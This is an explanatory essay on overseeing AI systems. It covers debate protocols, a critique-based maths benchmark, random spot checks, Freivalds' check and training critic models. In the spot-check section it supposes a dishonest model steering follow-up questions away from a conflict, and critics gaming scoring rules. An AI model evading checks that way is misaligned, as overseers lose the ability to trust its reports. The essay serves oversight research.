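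The same rule can defeat an honest prover. If $N$ really is prime, all 100 ranges are empty and the correct probability for each is 100%. An estimator that answers 99% is off by only one percentage point per range, so the prover will find it hard to win an argument about any one of them. Together, though, these errors are enough to change the conclusion about $N$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover can win to cases where it has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Arguments for non-existence that go through many cases fail this condition, because an exception in any one case reverses the conclusion. However, the prover needs only one stable argument and may be able to find one that doesn't go through many cases. For example, number theory provides short certificates that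 a number is prime.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. An honest estimator can still win on average against a false argument, using about as much computation as the prover. Wrongly rejecting a claim is safer than wrongly accepting one, but a supervisor will sometimes reject a correct report that a task is impossible.

The theory is also recent, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in its main theorem, which had defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. The main results cover only questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a checker could verify with access to human judgement. The protocol can therefore reduce the work of checking such a proof of non-existence, but it offers no guarantee for true claims that lack one.

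### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Few experiments have used these ideas on tasks that people find hard to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a mathematics test without an answer key. It counts an answer as correct if no other model can produce a specific objection that survives review.

Models write the questions as well as the answers. The model that writes a question also answers it, and the question enters the test only if that answer survives criticism from all the other models and none of them shows that the question is defective. Marro and colleagues call this step feasibility gating. Another model then answers the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts or criticises that answer.

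A critic can make three kinds of claim, each of which needs supporting evidence.

| Claim | Example of evidence | Result if reviewers uphold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is incorrect | A counterexample or a faulty step | The critic wins |
| The question is ill-posed | Two readings that give different answers | The question is dropped |
| The answer is too obscure to verify | A major step without a justification | The critic wins |

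The rule about obscurity partly defends against obfuscated arguments, because a critic can win by identifying a gap without proving that the missing step is false. After an optional exchange between the two sides, the uninvolved models vote on the claim. If those models disagree, people decide.

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total. They had up to five tries to write a valid question in each area. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. Seven models answered each of the 271 admitted questions, which gave 1,897 cases to score.

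The models gave an answer in 1,819 of these cases, and the questions' authors criticised 618 answers. The judging models unanimously upheld 566 of those criticisms and sent 44 to people. People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science judged 186 claims in about 90 hours, including disputes about the questions and claims from the preliminary experiments. If the 90 hours cover all 186 claims, each took about half an hour on average, even though the human judges could use any tools they liked.

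The resulting ranking of the models correlates well (between 0.82 and 0.85) with their scores on three mathematics competitions. It barely changed when Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with any one of the eight models. But the models differ so much in ability that even a mediocre judge could rank most of them correctly. In one published case, a model had confused two measures of an operator's size and admitted it. GPT-3.5 still voted in that model's favour and gave the admission as its reason.

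#### Whether criticism is easier than answering

Marro and colleagues also compared how well each model answered and critiqued, using GPT-5.4's verdicts as the ground truth. The share of answers it judged correct ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 across models, while its agreement with their critiques ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score for answers but one of the highest for critiques (0.95). They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

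The figures support a narrower conclusion. Marro and colleagues also report an F1 score for each model, which ignores cases where a critic correctly found no error. If there were no such cases, an agreement rate of $a$ would produce an F1 score of

$$\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

For GPT-3.5 this gives 0.976, which matches the published score, and the results for the other seven models are within 0.002 of theirs. Correct "no error" verdicts can therefore make up at most a few per cent of the sample. The agreement rates seem to measure mostly how often a reported error is real, and they are little evidence of whether a critic is reliable when it reports no error.

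The comparison also depends on a single model, GPT-5.4, to assess the answers. It is stronger than the eight models it assessed, but it may miss some of the same errors they do, and an answer whose error it misses would count as correct.

#### What survival means

If nobody produces a valid objection, Marro and colleagues write, "we know only that the answer survived scrutiny, not that it is correct". They had considered scoring question writing and error finding separately, but the results can't distinguish between the two skills. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and these explanations have opposite implications for the critic's score. An answer also survives if the critic misidentifies its flaw, even if the judges can see the real one.

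Comparing surviving answers to the same question can reveal missed errors. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues suggest that the test misses fewer errors as models improve. Strong models may also make the same mistakes, which would lower the rate because identical wrong answers are compatible.

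The test is least reliable when the author's answer to a question is that no object of some kind exists. The question can then pass even if such an object exists, because the other seven models failed to find it. Marro and colleagues warn that the method works only where wrong answers have a short, checkable disproof. A false claim of non-existence has one, the object itself, but critics still have to find it.

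### Why spot checks rarely find a single exception

A supervisor without a capable opponent could check part of the work at random. Suppose a system schedules 100 conference sessions and reports that no two conflict. There are $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ pairs of sessions. If one pair conflicts, checking 100 random pairs has a $100/4{,}950$, or about 2%, chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the supervisor would have to check 4,703 pairs.

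Random checks are much better at finding common errors.

| Conflicting pairs among 4,950 | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 96% |

Finding no conflict in a hundred checks is therefore good evidence that fewer than 3% of the pairs conflict, but almost no evidence that none do. If the organiser initially thought that one conflict and no conflicts were equally likely, the checks would lower the probability of a conflict only from 50% to 49.5%.

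Zhang and colleagues analyse a smaller schedule of ten sessions, allowing for human error. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements on the availability and overlap of speakers and rooms. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails whatever the model replies.

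If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, they need 332 passed checks to limit the chance of accepting a flawed schedule to 5%. Going through the list once would take only 100. Random selection needs more checks because it may repeat some requirements while missing the one the schedule violates. Longer reviews also raise the risk of rejecting a correct schedule, since one mistake by the organiser can end the review. The guaranteed minimum chance that a correct schedule passes all 332 checks is practically zero.

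Asking the model follow-up questions doesn't solve this. They may uncover a conflict, but a dishonest model could steer them away from it, so Zhang and colleagues count only the random draws towards the guarantee. If the organiser makes random draws in a fifth of the rounds and follows the conversation in the rest, the number of passed checks needed rises to 1,663.

### Structure that makes a spot check informative

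Random checks work well if one error affects many of the places where a checker might look. Freivalds' check of a matrix product, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example, has this property. Consider the product

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that a system reports 9 instead of 8 in the last position. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, say $(1,1)$, and multiplies each matrix by it in turn. The second matrix gives $(2,3)$, and multiplying that by the first gives $(8,18)$. The reported product gives $(8,19)$, which exposes the error. Two of the four possible lists expose it here, and in general at least half do.

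A 20×20 matrix product has 400 entries. Recomputing one random entry has a 0.25% chance of finding a single error, while one of Freivalds' checks has at least a 50% chance. Ten independent Freivalds checks would miss the error less than 0.1% of the time. The algebra makes the claim "no entry is wrong" easy to test, even though only one entry may be wrong. The sumcheck protocol relies on a similar effect.

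Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study when a supervisor can oversee one untrusted system without an opponent. They object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. In their setting, a computation depends on answers from a black box, such as human judgement or a database. They call the computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small share $\varepsilon$ of these answers changes. For a robust computation, the supervisor needs to look up roughly $1/\varepsilon$ answers.

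This agrees with the arithmetic for the schedule. A single conflict can reverse the verdict on 4,950 pairs, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below $1/4{,}950$, and the formula then requires no less work than checking every pair. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by asking several people each question and using the majority's answer. That protects the verdict from occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make a single real conflict easier to find.

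They also cover black boxes whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree, for which one lookup is enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a new point generally depends on the whole database, so someone trustworthy has to calculate it first.

Sometimes the supervisor can avoid sampling by asking for the same information in a more convenient form. Suppose all 100 sessions take place in one room, and the system lists them by starting time. If a session overlaps any later one on the list, it also overlaps the next one, because the next one starts no later than the rest. The organiser therefore has to compare only the 99 neighbouring pairs instead of all 4,950 pairs, and check that the list is complete and in order. With several rooms and speakers, each room and each speaker would need a separate list. Together these lists are a short certificate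 that the schedule has no conflicts.

Small checks are useful only if people can carry them out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' calculations, running Freivalds' check five times meets the targets for both kinds of error, but running it four times accepts too many wrong products and running it six times rejects too many correct ones. The calculation assumes a level of human reliability that nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

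### "No flaw" labels for training critics

Training a model to criticise other models' work requires examples with flaws and examples without them. A flaw is easy to document because a reviewer can point to the faulty step. The label "no flaw" is a claim that no flaw exists anywhere in the work, but it often means only that a reviewer found none.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents contain a flaw, but human reviewers find only six of them and label the other 994 documents flawless. A critic then finds nine of the flawed documents, including those six. According to the labels, it caught every flaw and raised three false alarms. In fact, it missed one flawed document, and the three alarms were correct. If the developer rewards agreement with the labels, training will discourage the critic from reporting the kinds of flaw that reviewers usually miss.

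False alarms are a problem too. If the critic also objects to 5% of the 990 sound documents, it will raise about 50 false objections and nine correct ones. Someone then has to check about 59 documents to confirm nine flaws. The critic's silence is still informative, since only about one in 941 of the documents it doesn't object to has a flaw, compared with one in 100 at the start. These numbers are for a good critic, unlike GPT-4.1, which missed most of the wrong steps in the olympiad proofs.

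Marro and colleagues provide the best measurement of false objections here. GPT-5.4 disagreed with 4% to 12% of the models' critiques. If most of those critiques reported errors, roughly the same share of error reports were false. The critiques were of mathematics, and each critic had reviewed its own criticism up to five times. The rates may be higher for work with vaguer standards.

A developer can avoid most "no flaw" labels by judging each objection separately. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for an objection that reviewers uphold, loses $c$ points for one that they reject, and gets nothing for staying silent. If it believes an objection has a probability $p$ of being upheld, reporting it pays when

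$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the critic should report any objection that is more likely than not to be upheld, and with $c = 4$, only those that are at least 80% likely to be upheld. Reviewers only have to examine the objections, so the critic can still be rewarded for finding a flaw that earlier reviewers missed.

The rules must also discourage critics from trying many objections in the hope that one succeeds. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring a critic to name the *first* mistake in a proof, so that it can't move on to another step after losing an argument. Marro and colleagues let a critic win if any of its substantive objections is right, even if others are wrong, but reject critiques that make too many claims. They saw no such critiques, though critics trained for a long time under this rule might learn to produce them.

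This scoring rule doesn't measure how many flaws a critic misses. A developer can estimate that by planting known flaws in some documents and counting how many the critic reports. If it finds 90 of 100, then when it reports no similar flaws in another document, that is some evidence that there are none. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, for the same reason that edited questions can be easy to spot. The documents may also contain flaws that nobody planted, so reviewers still have to read any objections that don't match a planted flaw.

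Planting flaws could also help prevent the cycle that Irving and colleagues describe. If a critic reviews only honest, careful work, training doesn't reward it for searching and may gradually remove its ability to search. Regularly planting flaws keeps searching rewarded, and a drop in the share the critic finds would warn the developer that its failure to report a flaw has become less reliable evidence that there is none.
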